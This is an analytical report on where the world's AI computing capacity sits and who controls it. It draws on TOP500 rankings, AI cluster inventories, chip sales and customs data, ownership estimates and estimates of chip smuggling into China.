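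### One company, several campuses

Large companies have a different reason to split a training run, which is to get enough electricity. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out that five gigawatts are hard to find in one place in the United States but easier to find across several counties or states. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a possible 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. The article predicts that developers will build single sites of several gigawatts first, since these are simpler to run.

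Microsoft, Google and others are already building gigawatt-scale data centres with dedicated fibre between them, according to Epoch AI. With enough fibre, a company can keep using ordinary synchronous training and send the gradients between campuses. DiLoCo needs much less bandwidth. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, more than 20 times faster than would have been possible with conventional synchronisation on those links. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method reduced the required bandwidth from 198 gigabits a second to 0.84.

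Google's test used a small model, perhaps a hundredth of the size of a frontier model or less, and doesn't show how Google trains its main models. SpaceX reportedly had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link its own sites, which also suggests that linking campuses is harder in practice. Mismatched chips may become less of a problem, since the Google team combined two generations of its TPUs in one run without losing quality.

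*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats hyperscalers training across their own sites and communities training over the internet as separate developments, and the two affect concentration differently. A multi-campus run spreads machines geographically but leaves them with the same owner, and it doesn't reduce the cost. Very few companies could pay for the dozen sites of a 10-gigawatt run, which would cost roughly $300 billion to $400 billion at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, depending on whether the 10 gigawatts include cooling.

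The same technique makes scattered chips more valuable to a company that already has many of them. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated a training run that borrowed idle chips at other sites for part of the day. With four times the usual number of groups of chips during those periods, training took 62% of the normal time.

Some of the sites could be abroad, which would change where the data centres are more than who controls the model. A government that hosts one of eight sites couldn't stop a decoupled run by switching its site off, because the other seven would continue. It might be able to seize a copy of the model, since each site in a DiLoCo run holds a complete one. Owners therefore have a reason to keep such sites in countries they trust.

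DiLoCo might suit a group of countries with medium-sized clusters better than it suits volunteers. Eight governments contributing 2,500 H100s each would have 20,000 chips. At 40% utilisation, these would perform 10^26 FLOP in 146 days, or about 220 days if DiLoCo made training take 1.5 times as long. Both times are shorter than Epoch AI's estimate of the longest sensible run. The governments would still have to buy the chips and agree on what to train and who may use it.

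### Doing more with each operation

Whether a training run of 10^26 FLOP is worth having depends on how fast algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale of ability, which allows comparisons over a longer period than any one benchmark. It estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year, so a developer needs about a sixth of the computing to reach the same score a year later. That is higher than Epoch AI's estimate of three times a year, although Ho and colleagues consider their result broadly consistent with earlier work.

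If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model as capable as Astra would take 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train two years later, or 76 days on 10,000 H100s. If it improves threefold a year, training would take 10^26 FLOP, or about 300 days on the same chips. Both calculations assume that the developer knows the improved methods, many of which companies keep secret.

Chinese developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trained capable models with a modest amount of computing. DeepSeek disclosed in its technical report of December 2024 that DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula, this comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, from July 2025, used 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, or 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Two months after DeepSeek-V3, xAI released a model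 that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, at least 30 times as much as either. Both Chinese models are now more than a year old, and their successors may well have needed more computing.

A machine with a peak of one exaFLOP/s at 16 bits could have trained DeepSeek-V3 in about three months, but would need 74 years for Astra. DeepSeek had to use H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips. Avraham and colleagues note that because of those slower links, DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism and limited how many servers it sent each token's data to. The company reported that the training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, excluding earlier research and experiments.

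More surprisingly, most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP, even though some of them advanced the frontier. According to backslashN, Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Nesov guesses in the same discussion that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has said publicly that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their data. A newcomer with the same amount of computing therefore probably wouldn't produce an equally good model.

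Many governments and mid-sized companies could still afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Finishing it in 8.6 months would take about 11,000 H100s, which would draw about 13 megawatts with their servers and network. At Epoch AI's figure for cost per gigawatt, a data centre of that size would cost roughly $500 million. Efficiency therefore lowers the entry price, and a country that only needs a model as good as last year's best may be able to afford one.

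A sixfold improvement doesn't help a smaller developer catch up with a larger one that uses the same methods, because it multiplies what both can do and leaves the ratio between them unchanged. The larger one may even gain more. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small runs and a lot in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a mixture of experts is 1.1 times as efficient as a conventional model at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. Owners of large clusters may also use the computing they save to train bigger models. Nesov expects the run that Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 to use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, though this is an outsider's guess.

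Finding algorithmic improvements also takes computing. Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in ability but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. According to the Chinese technology site 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), his reason is that experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning all need a great deal of it. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Part of that presumably pays for serving customers, but the $500 million data centre would still equal only about 5% of that quarter's spending.

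Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how the two inputs combine:

progress in algorithms ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Under this model, a laboratory with equally good researchers and a tenth of the computing would improve its algorithms about 35% as fast. The exponents are assumed rather than measured, but it seems right that researchers can't tell which of their ideas work without using computing to test them. A follower can easily copy published methods but has trouble keeping pace with unpublished ones.

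According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP. If he is right, the size of a country's largest cluster will matter less than the total computing its developers can use, since experiments can run on many smaller clusters. That would weaken the technical case for one giant site, but it wouldn't by itself let countries with few chips catch up.

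## What supercomputer rankings and site inventories show

The TOP500 has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993, and a Chinese machine held first place in November 2026. Researchers' public inventories of AI clusters show the United States far ahead. The results differ because the two counts cover different machines, measure performance at different numerical precisions and rely on different owners to disclose their machines.

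### How the TOP500 measures speed

The TOP500's test, HPL, solves n linear equations with n unknowns, written Ax = b. The program fills the matrix A, a table of n × n coefficients, with random numbers and then applies Gaussian elimination, the method that schools teach for two or three equations. It subtracts multiples of one equation from the others to remove an unknown, repeats this until one equation has a single unknown left, and works backwards from there. To share the job among thousands of processors, it cuts the matrix into blocks, and most of the work then consists of multiplying these blocks. At the end it checks that the solution is accurate enough for 64-bit arithmetic. The score is the number of operations divided by the time:

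speed = (2/3 × n³ + 2 × n²) ÷ running time

Each operator chooses the matrix size, n. The number of operations grows with n³ but the amount of data only with n², so in a larger problem the processors do more arithmetic for each number they exchange. Operators therefore tend to choose the largest matrix that fits into memory. Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), who compile the TOP500, list an n of 37,647,359 for the Chinese machine LineShine. That matrix takes up 11.3 petabytes at 64 bits per entry. Solving it takes about 3.6 × 10^22 operations, so at LineShine's listed speed the run lasted about four and a half hours.

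Machines perform close to their best on HPL because multiplying dense blocks of numbers keeps their processors busy. The organisers also publish results for a second test, HPCG, whose matrix is almost all zeros, as in many physical simulations. Processors spend most of this test fetching data. LineShine leads here too, but at 22 petaFLOP/s, only 1% of its HPL speed. AI training resembles HPL more than HPCG, though it uses lower precision.

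### The five exascale machines

Five machines on the list reach at least one exaFLOP/s on HPL. The speeds below come from TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), and the dates from Günsch's *445.000 im Durchschnitt*. Neither the order nor the speeds changed between June and November 2026.

| Rank | Machine | Site | First listed | HPL speed (exaFLOP/s) | Processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
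| 1 | LineShine | National Supercomputing Centre, Shenzhen, China | June 2026 | 2.198 | Chinese LX2 CPUs |
| 2 | El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, United States | November 2024 | 1.809 | AMD MI300A |
| 3 | Frontier | Oak Ridge National Laboratory, United States | June 2022 | 1.353 | AMD CPUs and GPUs |
| 4 | Aurora | Argonne National Laboratory, United States | November 2023 | 1.012 | Intel CPUs and GPUs |
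| 5 | JUPITER Booster | Jülich Supercomputing Centre, Germany | June 2025 | 1.000 | Nvidia GH200 |

All five serve public institutions. El Capitan is at Lawrence Livermore, which designs nuclear weapons, and it mainly simulates how the weapons in the American stockpile age and whether they would still work. The United States has relied on such simulations since it stopped explosive testing in 1992. Frontier and Aurora also run for the Department of Energy (TOP500, *Highlights*, 2026), but mainly for civilian research. JUPITER belongs to EuroHPC, a joint programme through which the EU and European governments buy supercomputers. In November 2025, it became the first machine outside the United States with an official exascale result. China has published less about what LineShine is for. Morgan (2026), in *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing*, mentions both weapons design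 and general science as reasons for China to build machines like it.

LineShine uses only general-purpose processors (CPUs), about 45,000 of them with 304 cores each, while the other four machines do most of their arithmetic on GPUs or similar accelerators. According to Morgan, the Shenzhen centre designed the CPUs with Huawei. A machine without accelerators is simpler to build and program, because software doesn't have to move work between two kinds of chip, and its size depends mostly on the available space and power. LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts and does about 15% less work per watt than El Capitan. ITPro's *A Chinese supercomputer just secured first place on the Top500 list* relays the suggestion that American chip bans led China to this design. That is plausible, since the bans target accelerators, but China also built CPU-only supercomputers before the bans reached today's AI chips.

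The design does much worse on AI work. On HPL-MxP, the variant of HPL that allows lower precision, El Capitan reaches 16.7 exaFLOP/s, 9.2 times its HPL speed. LineShine reaches 7.9 exaFLOP/s, only 3.6 times its HPL speed, and drops to fourth place, behind all three American machines. Even at this speed, which is optimistic for training, LineShine would need 3.8 years to match the estimated training compute of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

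JUPITER is probably a better machine for training than LineShine, despite having less than half its HPL score. JUPITER's TOP500 entry lists 4,801,344 cores, counting 72 CPU cores and 132 GPU processing units for each GH200, which works out at 23,536 GH200s. Each contains a GPU of the same generation and speed as the H100. At 40% utilisation, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in about four months, compared with almost five months for LineShine on the optimistic assumption. But the scientists who normally share JUPITER would have to do without it during that time.

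### Machines missing from the ranking

The TOP500 includes only machines whose operators submit a result. The Next Platform (2025) reported that China's national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a large centre in Illinois, were boycotting the list, even if they ran HPL when they installed a new machine. JUPITER became the fourth official exascale machine in November 2025, and insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reported then that China was known to have several exascale machines it had not entered.

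Morgan names two of the Chinese supercomputers missing from the TOP500 list: OceanLight in Qingdao, with a theoretical peak of about 1.5 exaFLOP/s, and Tianhe-3A in Guangzhou, with 2.05. LineShine reaches 80% of its peak on HPL. If the other two did as well, OceanLight would score about 1.2 exaFLOP/s and rank fifth, and Tianhe-3A would score about 1.6 and rank third. Counting LineShine, China would then have three exascale machines, as many as the United States. Morgan suspects that there are more. LineShine was submitted in June 2026, but TOP500 (2026) mentions no other big Chinese system in November.

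The number of machines per country is even less informative. The United States has 163 of the 500 and China has 18, which puts China in seventh place, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). In November 2021 China had 173, according to *TOP500新增28套超算*, an article on the Chinese investor site 东方财富网. The count fell because Chinese operators largely stopped submitting new machines, and the old ones gradually dropped off the list as the minimum speed rose. The 2021 figure was also misleading. Morgan complains that many entries from cloud and telecom companies, mainly Chinese ones, do no real supercomputing work. Such a company can run HPL on a group of ordinary servers and enter the result.

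The largest AI clusters are also missing, only partly because they are designed for low-precision arithmetic. The 200,000 chips in xAI's Colossus in March 2025 had a combined 64-bit peak of up to 13.4 exaFLOP/s. Even at half of that, Colossus would have scored three times as high on HPL as LineShine does now. It isn't in the top ten because xAI never submitted a result. An AI company has little reason to tune a whole cluster and take it out of service for hours for a test that its customers don't care about. Microsoft did enter Eagle, an H100 system in its Azure cloud, in 2023, and it still ranks seventh.

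Numerical precision would matter more for newer clusters. A cluster of 200,000 Nvidia B300s would have a 64-bit peak of only 0.26 exaFLOP/s. It would be far better than Colossus at training models but too slow on HPL for the top ten, which currently requires 0.435 exaFLOP/s.

### The fewest new entries since 1993

Only 27 of the 500 machines in the November 2026 TOP500 ranking were new, by far the fewest in its history. The fastest new machine, South Korea's HANGANG, entered in 12th place with 0.34 exaFLOP/s, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026). The combined speed of all 500 machines rose by 4.4% in six months, to 19.57 exaFLOP/s.

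A popular explanation for the low number is that AI data centres "soak up new hardware", as Shilov (2026) puts it in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*. The organisers have been more cautious. The Russian trade publication Открытые системы reports in *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026) that they noted a shift towards AI "factories", and from machines built for record speed to machines that handle many jobs for many users. That is a change in what people build, and doesn't necessarily mean that supercomputing centres can't get chips.

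The decline began well before the AI boom, so competition from AI can't explain all of it, though it probably plays a part. 东方财富网 counts 133 new machines in June 2018 and only 39 in June 2022, several months before the release of ChatGPT. Companies have also lost interest in the ranking. The number of industrial machines fell from 258 in November 2021 to 146 five years later, and only two of the latest newcomers belong to industry. Morgan blames budgets more than technology for the slow growth of supercomputing.

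The choice of chips also lowers the scores. Half of the newcomers use Nvidia's Blackwell chips, mostly B200s, according to 东方财富网, which counts 28 newcomers instead of 27. A B200 is slower than an H100 at 64-bit arithmetic, so a university that buys B200s for AI research gets a lower HPL score per chip. The list's total speed therefore understates how much computing such institutions have added.

### An inventory built for AI

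Pilz and colleagues tried to fill this gap by collecting data on AI clusters from company announcements, news reports and published models. They also used TOP500 entries with large numbers of GPUs, so the two counts overlap. For each system they looked for the number and type of chips, the starting date, the owner and the location, and calculated its speed by adding up the advertised peak speeds of the chips. Operators therefore don't have to run a test or submit anything. But the result is theoretical, and a cluster with a poor network gets the same figure as one with the same chips and an excellent network.

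A new system counts only if it has AI chips on one campus and at least 1% of the leading system's performance. This threshold rises with the leader's performance, so a cluster that would have been impressive in 2020 may be too small to enter the dataset in 2025, although older systems remain in it. The dataset leaves out the many small clusters that universities and companies use for research and for running finished models, so it measures capacity for large training runs better than it measures AI computing in general.

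The study covers the beginning of 2019 to early 2025. To find out how much they had missed, Pilz and colleagues compared their total with estimates of chip production and sales. The dataset contained about 10% of the performance of all AI chips ever made and about 15% of the performance of those owned by the largest companies. Coverage was much better for the 25 largest known training runs, where the dataset included about half of the systems used.

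The performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months, according to a trend line through 57 systems that were among the world's ten fastest when they started. In the paper's main text, Colossus is over 50 times as fast as Summit, an American government supercomputer that led in 2019. A footnote in the first version misprints Summit's 16-bit performance as 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Summit had 27,648 Nvidia V100s with 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s each, or about 3.5 × 10^18 in total. That makes Colossus almost 60 times as fast, which is consistent with the main text.

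The growth rate also depends heavily on the starting point. Between January 2019 and March 2025, growth of 2.5-fold a year would have multiplied the record by about 285, far more than the corrected figure of 60. From Summit to Colossus, the record grew only about 1.9-fold a year. Summit was well above the trend line, like several other large machines of 2017 and 2018. Pilz and colleagues argue that these machines were mainly for scientific research, not large training runs, so they may not be comparable with later systems. The faster rate seems more appropriate for clusters that companies built to train models, but it describes a period in which AI companies were catching up with government supercomputers as well as improving on each other.

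Companies' share of total performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The fastest company system became 2.7 times as fast each year, and the fastest public system 1.9 times as fast, so the ratio between their speeds grew about eightfold over six years. Companies also built many more systems to serve a growing number of users. Their real share may be even higher, because public institutions usually announce their machines, while some companies disclose less. Google, for example, uses its TPUs mostly in its own data centres and publishes little about where they are.

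The dataset misses at least 80% of the world's capacity, so its shares of 75% for the United States and 15% for China could be badly wrong, particularly since Chinese owners may have reasons for secrecy. Even so, the United States is ahead of China. If the dataset covers 15% of world capacity and other countries have a tenth of the rest, China would need about half of all the missing capacity to match the United States, more than three times its share of the dataset. Epoch AI's estimates from customs and production data rule this out, since they give the United States 72% of the computing added since 2022 and China about 10%.

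### The largest sites in late 2026

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* names SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, as the world's largest AI data centre. The previous leader, the original Colossus, is also in Tennessee and now also belongs to SpaceX. It gained only a little over 20,000 chips between March 2025 and May 2026. Its owner expanded at a new site with newer chips instead.

The best-documented comparison with China concerns Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips. In a November 2026 study, Ben Cottier of Epoch AI estimates that it has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in the United States. If the leading site's capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, Horinger has the capacity that the leader had about three years earlier.

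Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call Horinger one of China's largest data centres, though a site that Epoch AI hasn't identified could be larger. With that reservation, the American lead in total computing is roughly sevenfold, and the gap between individual sites is about twice as wide. China's chips seem to be spread over more and smaller sites. This dispersal matters much more for pretraining than for serving users or reinforcement learning.

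Horinger still easily passes the 1% threshold that Pilz and colleagues use, so an updated version of their dataset would include it. Few countries have any site that passes. JUPITER had about 12% as many chips as Colossus in March 2025, but it has a far smaller percentage of Colossus 2's count.

### The extrapolation to 2030

Pilz and colleagues also projected what the leading AI supercomputer would be like in June 2030 if all their trends continued. The table lists their projections, the figures for Colossus, and values for November 2026 calculated from the same growth rates.

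| | Colossus, March 2025 | Same growth to November 2026 | Extrapolation to June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (FLOP/s) | 2.0 × 10^20 | 9 × 10^20 | 2 × 10^22 |
| AI chips | 200,000 | 440,000 | 2 million |
| Hardware cost | $7 billion | $20 billion | $200 billion |
| Power | 300 megawatts | 870 megawatts | 9 gigawatts |

The power figure fits well with the gigawatt-scale sites that Microsoft, Google and others are building, since the trend reaches one gigawatt around January 2027. The supply of chips has also kept up. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity companies add worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, the same rate as in the older dataset. This worldwide figure supports the extrapolation only if the largest site keeps roughly the same share of the total. Growth has slowed from about sixfold in 2023, and there are signs of a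 further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. If the leading site were on trend in November 2026 but then only doubled in speed each year, it would reach about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP/s by June 2030, roughly half the extrapolated speed.

The cost and power figures are consistent. A site that draws 9 gigawatts can supply about 6.4 to 7.5 gigawatts to its computing equipment and needs the rest for cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI currently estimates that servers and networking cost $26 billion per gigawatt, so this equipment would cost $170 billion to $195 billion. Land, buildings and power supply would bring the total to between $240 billion and $285 billion.

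The chip figure depends on large improvements in hardware. Each of the two million chips would have to reach 10^16 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, ten times the speed of an H100 and more than four times that of a B200. The number of chips is also considerably uncertain, since Pilz and colleagues give a 90% interval of 1.5 to 1.8 for its annual growth factor. Starting from Colossus, that range gives 1.7 to 4.4 million chips by June 2030.

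Pilz and colleagues expect the money and chips to be available and see power as the main obstacle. Nine gigawatts is the output of about nine nuclear reactors, more than any existing industrial site uses. Companies may therefore split the machine among several campuses, as Google has begun to test with small models. The largest single site would then fall short of the extrapolation even if the largest training runs kept growing on schedule. This makes the 9-gigawatt campus the least likely part of the forecast. Developments up to late 2026 give little reason to doubt the underlying growth in total computing.

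### Why the two counts rank countries differently

China has the fastest machine in the TOP500, LineShine, but the United States has the next three, which together are almost twice as fast. A ranking by country would put the United States first. The list probably understates China's strength because it omits OceanLight and Tianhe-3A. It also omits xAI's clusters and most of those belonging to Microsoft, Google and other American companies, which together are much larger than the two missing Chinese machines.

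The remaining difference comes largely from what the machines are for. A government can pay for a fast computer for weapons research or climate models almost regardless of the market. LineShine needed about 45,000 processors, which China could design and obtain despite American restrictions. Leading in AI computing requires hundreds of thousands of the most advanced chips at each of several sites, and new ones every year. The contrast is clearest at Huawei, which helped design the processor of the world's top-ranked supercomputer but whose AI site, Horinger, has 7% of the capacity of the leading one.

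LineShine would probably not appear in Pilz and colleagues' inventory. Its mixed-precision speed of 7.9 exaFLOP/s exceeded the March 2025 threshold of 2 exaFLOP/s, but its CPUs lack the dedicated low-precision hardware that the inventory's definition of an AI chip requires. El Capitan, Frontier and JUPITER use chips that meet the definition, so a government machine can count towards a country's AI capacity if it uses GPUs.

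European countries and Japan also do better in the TOP500 than in AI computing. Besides JUPITER, the top ten includes two Italian machines, both owned by the energy company Eni, and one each from Japan and Switzerland. Germany, Japan and Britain now have only a marginal share of the AI inventory. These countries still buy respectable supercomputers through public programmes, but they have no cloud companies or AI developers that order chips on the scale of Microsoft or xAI. A high TOP500 ranking is therefore some evidence of a government's commitment to scientific computing, but a poor guide to whether companies in that country can train a frontier model at home.

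## What chip sales and customs records show

Inventories of AI clusters miss at least 80% of the world's capacity, partly because companies don't have to announce their data centres. Coverage is especially poor for China, and a note from the Federal Reserve (2026) describes its figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds. Chip purchases are harder to hide because a handful of firms design nearly all AI chips, most of those firms publish quarterly accounts, and almost every advanced chip passes through Taiwan on its way to a data centre. Analysts use sales and customs records to estimate how much AI computing capacity exists, then divide the total by location, owner and user.

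### From company accounts to computing capacity

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* combines companies' earnings reports with figures from analysts and journalists on prices and volumes. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

capacity sold = (revenue ÷ average price per chip) × H100-equivalents per chip

Nvidia publishes the revenue of its data-centre business but not how many chips of each model it sells, so the prices and the mix of models are the least certain parts of any estimate based on that revenue. The mix matters because a B200 counts as 2.3 H100s, and it can change a lot within a few months, as it did for Google's TPUs. Broadcom, which develops TPUs with Google, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because the newer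 chips were more powerful.

Global AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI's study of chip smuggling, puts 660,000 H100-equivalents at roughly 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million.

Sales figures alone can't show where the chips are. Nvidia often sells through server manufacturers and distributors, so the buyer it records may be in a different country from the data centre that uses the chips.

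### Where the chips went

Ordinary trade statistics are a poor guide to who gets the world's chips. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) illustrates this with the United States, which uses about a quarter of the world's chips and makes about a tenth, so it must import about 15% of world production. Yet it recorded only $40 billion of chip imports in 2023, or 3% of the world total. Most of the missing chips arrive inside phones and computers, so customs records don't count them as chips. Many chips also cross a border between manufacture and packaging, so they can appear in the statistics more than once. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* lists Hong Kong as the largest importer of processors in 2023, but Hong Kong re-exports many of them.

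Advanced AI chips are easier to trace because nearly all of them go through packaging in Taiwan, where factories mount the processor and its stacks of memory on a common base. Analysts can therefore start from Taiwan and look for chips and servers arriving elsewhere. Epoch AI did this for its AI Chip Imports explorer, launched in October 2026, and added an estimate of the chips China makes itself. It found that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

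The American share is rising and reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). If sales have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2022, that half-year accounts for a little over a third of total sales over the period, and the American share before 2026 was only about 68%. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the American share of frontier capacity at the end of 2025 at about 75%. The two methods therefore seem to differ by several percentage points even when the same institute applies them.

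About 18% of the world total went to all other countries combined, including Japan, South Korea, India and those in Europe, the Gulf and South-East Asia. Even a country that received a tenth of that would have less than 2% of the total.

China's share is about 18% by number of chips but 10% by computing power, so the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. One explanation is China's reliance on weaker chip models, along with American export controls. The clearest example is the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with those controls. China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's launch in 2024 and the American restrictions of April 2025. Epoch AI converts this to around 220,000 H100-equivalents. An H20 has about 15% of the 8-bit speed of an H100, so the actual number of chips was closer to 1.5 million.

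Customs records can't show who owns a chip after it arrives, who rents it, or whether anyone has switched it on. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports to the mainland. An H200 is as fast as an H100, so this stockpile equals nearly a third of all the AI computing China had at the end of 2025. Counting Hong Kong as part of China would greatly increase China's import figures, but the stored chips don't yet add to the computing Chinese companies can use there.

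Export licences are weaker evidence of working machines than sales or customs records. American officials approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, but the records mark them as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

### Who owns them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Their share is close to the 72% of capacity located in the United States only by coincidence, because the five companies own many chips abroad and other American companies, such as SpaceX and the cloud provider CoreWeave, own many at home. American companies together must therefore own more than 71%.

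The estimate depends mostly on Nvidia, which gives only a rough breakdown of its customers. It said several times that large cloud companies accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue. To divide this among individual companies, Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates, which put Microsoft at about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue and Meta at 9.5%. Data centres brought in about 88% of that revenue, so the two shares work out to roughly 21% and 11% of data-centre sales.

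Epoch AI then compared the results with what the companies spent on buildings and equipment. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia would have received a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending while Meta was rapidly expanding its AI facilities. Epoch AI considered that implausible, so it raised the share to about 13%. Meta's announcements fit the estimates reasonably well. In January 2024, the company said it planned to buy 340,000 chips of the H100's generation that year, about 12.5% of Nvidia's estimated sales of them.

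The five companies made up just over 55% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. Their share of all capacity is higher, at 71%, largely because Epoch AI credits every TPU to Google and every Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, to Amazon. This assumption will become less accurate as Broadcom starts selling TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic. The data also leave out smaller chipmakers, including China's Cambricon, and do not account for smuggling.

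Ownership is a better guide than location to whose laws apply to a company, but it doesn't show who controls the hardware. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes the country where a firm has its headquarters from the country where it operates. It divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements. Swiss companies are active in nine of them, but only one takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese firms are active in one, while four take place in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov stress that neither headquarters nor operations alone give a government control.

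### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, while Google and Meta use much of theirs for purposes other than frontier AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much hardware five American developers had available for research, training and inference in December 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
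|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Together they had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, between a quarter and a third of the world's stock. The rest served other cloud customers, older kinds of AI such as advertising and recommendation systems, and developers elsewhere.

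The figures for OpenAI are the best supported because it has published its power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. At the median estimate, each H100-equivalent draws about 1.1 kilowatts. An actual H100 needs around 1.5 to 1.7 kilowatts, including its share of servers, network and cooling, so the estimate is plausible for a fleet with many newer, more efficient chips. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are so wide because Epoch AI has to guess how the parent company divides its chips between the AI laboratory, cloud customers and other uses.

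OpenAI divided its computing in 2025 about evenly between inference and research, which includes training. Its training run for GPT-6 Astra used chips equivalent to roughly 230,000 H100s, which would have been only about 13% of its capacity at the end of that year. A country can therefore have many times the computing power that a frontier training run requires, but its developers may still be unable to do one if no single company can assemble enough chips.

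The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, projects that the top five American developers will have on average ten times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts at the end of 2026. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, narrows its gap by renting computing power abroad. In customs records, a Malaysian data centre counts as Malaysia's even if ByteDance rents all of it, so a count by location understates how much computing power Chinese developers can use.

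### Smuggled and re-exported chips

Smuggling causes the largest known error in estimates of China's AI computing. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, about a third of its total. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the upper end, smuggling would have supplied more than half of the total.

Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. The first uses evidence of diversion, meaning chips that leave legitimate supply chains. The diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Some of these allegations may be false or exaggerated, which lowers the estimate, but most smuggling probably goes undetected, which raises it. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of the total, with a range of 10 to 80%, and gets a median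 estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The second is resale inside China. The method multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips, and adds an allowance for buyers who avoid dealers. This gives about 700,000 chips for the whole period. The two results agree quite well, but the ranges are so wide that this isn't strong confirmation.

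Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged diversion. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, although the indictment explicitly says only that $510 million worth reached China. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at the company's sites. The remaining 50,000 or so may be in China, in storage or somewhere Nvidia did not look.

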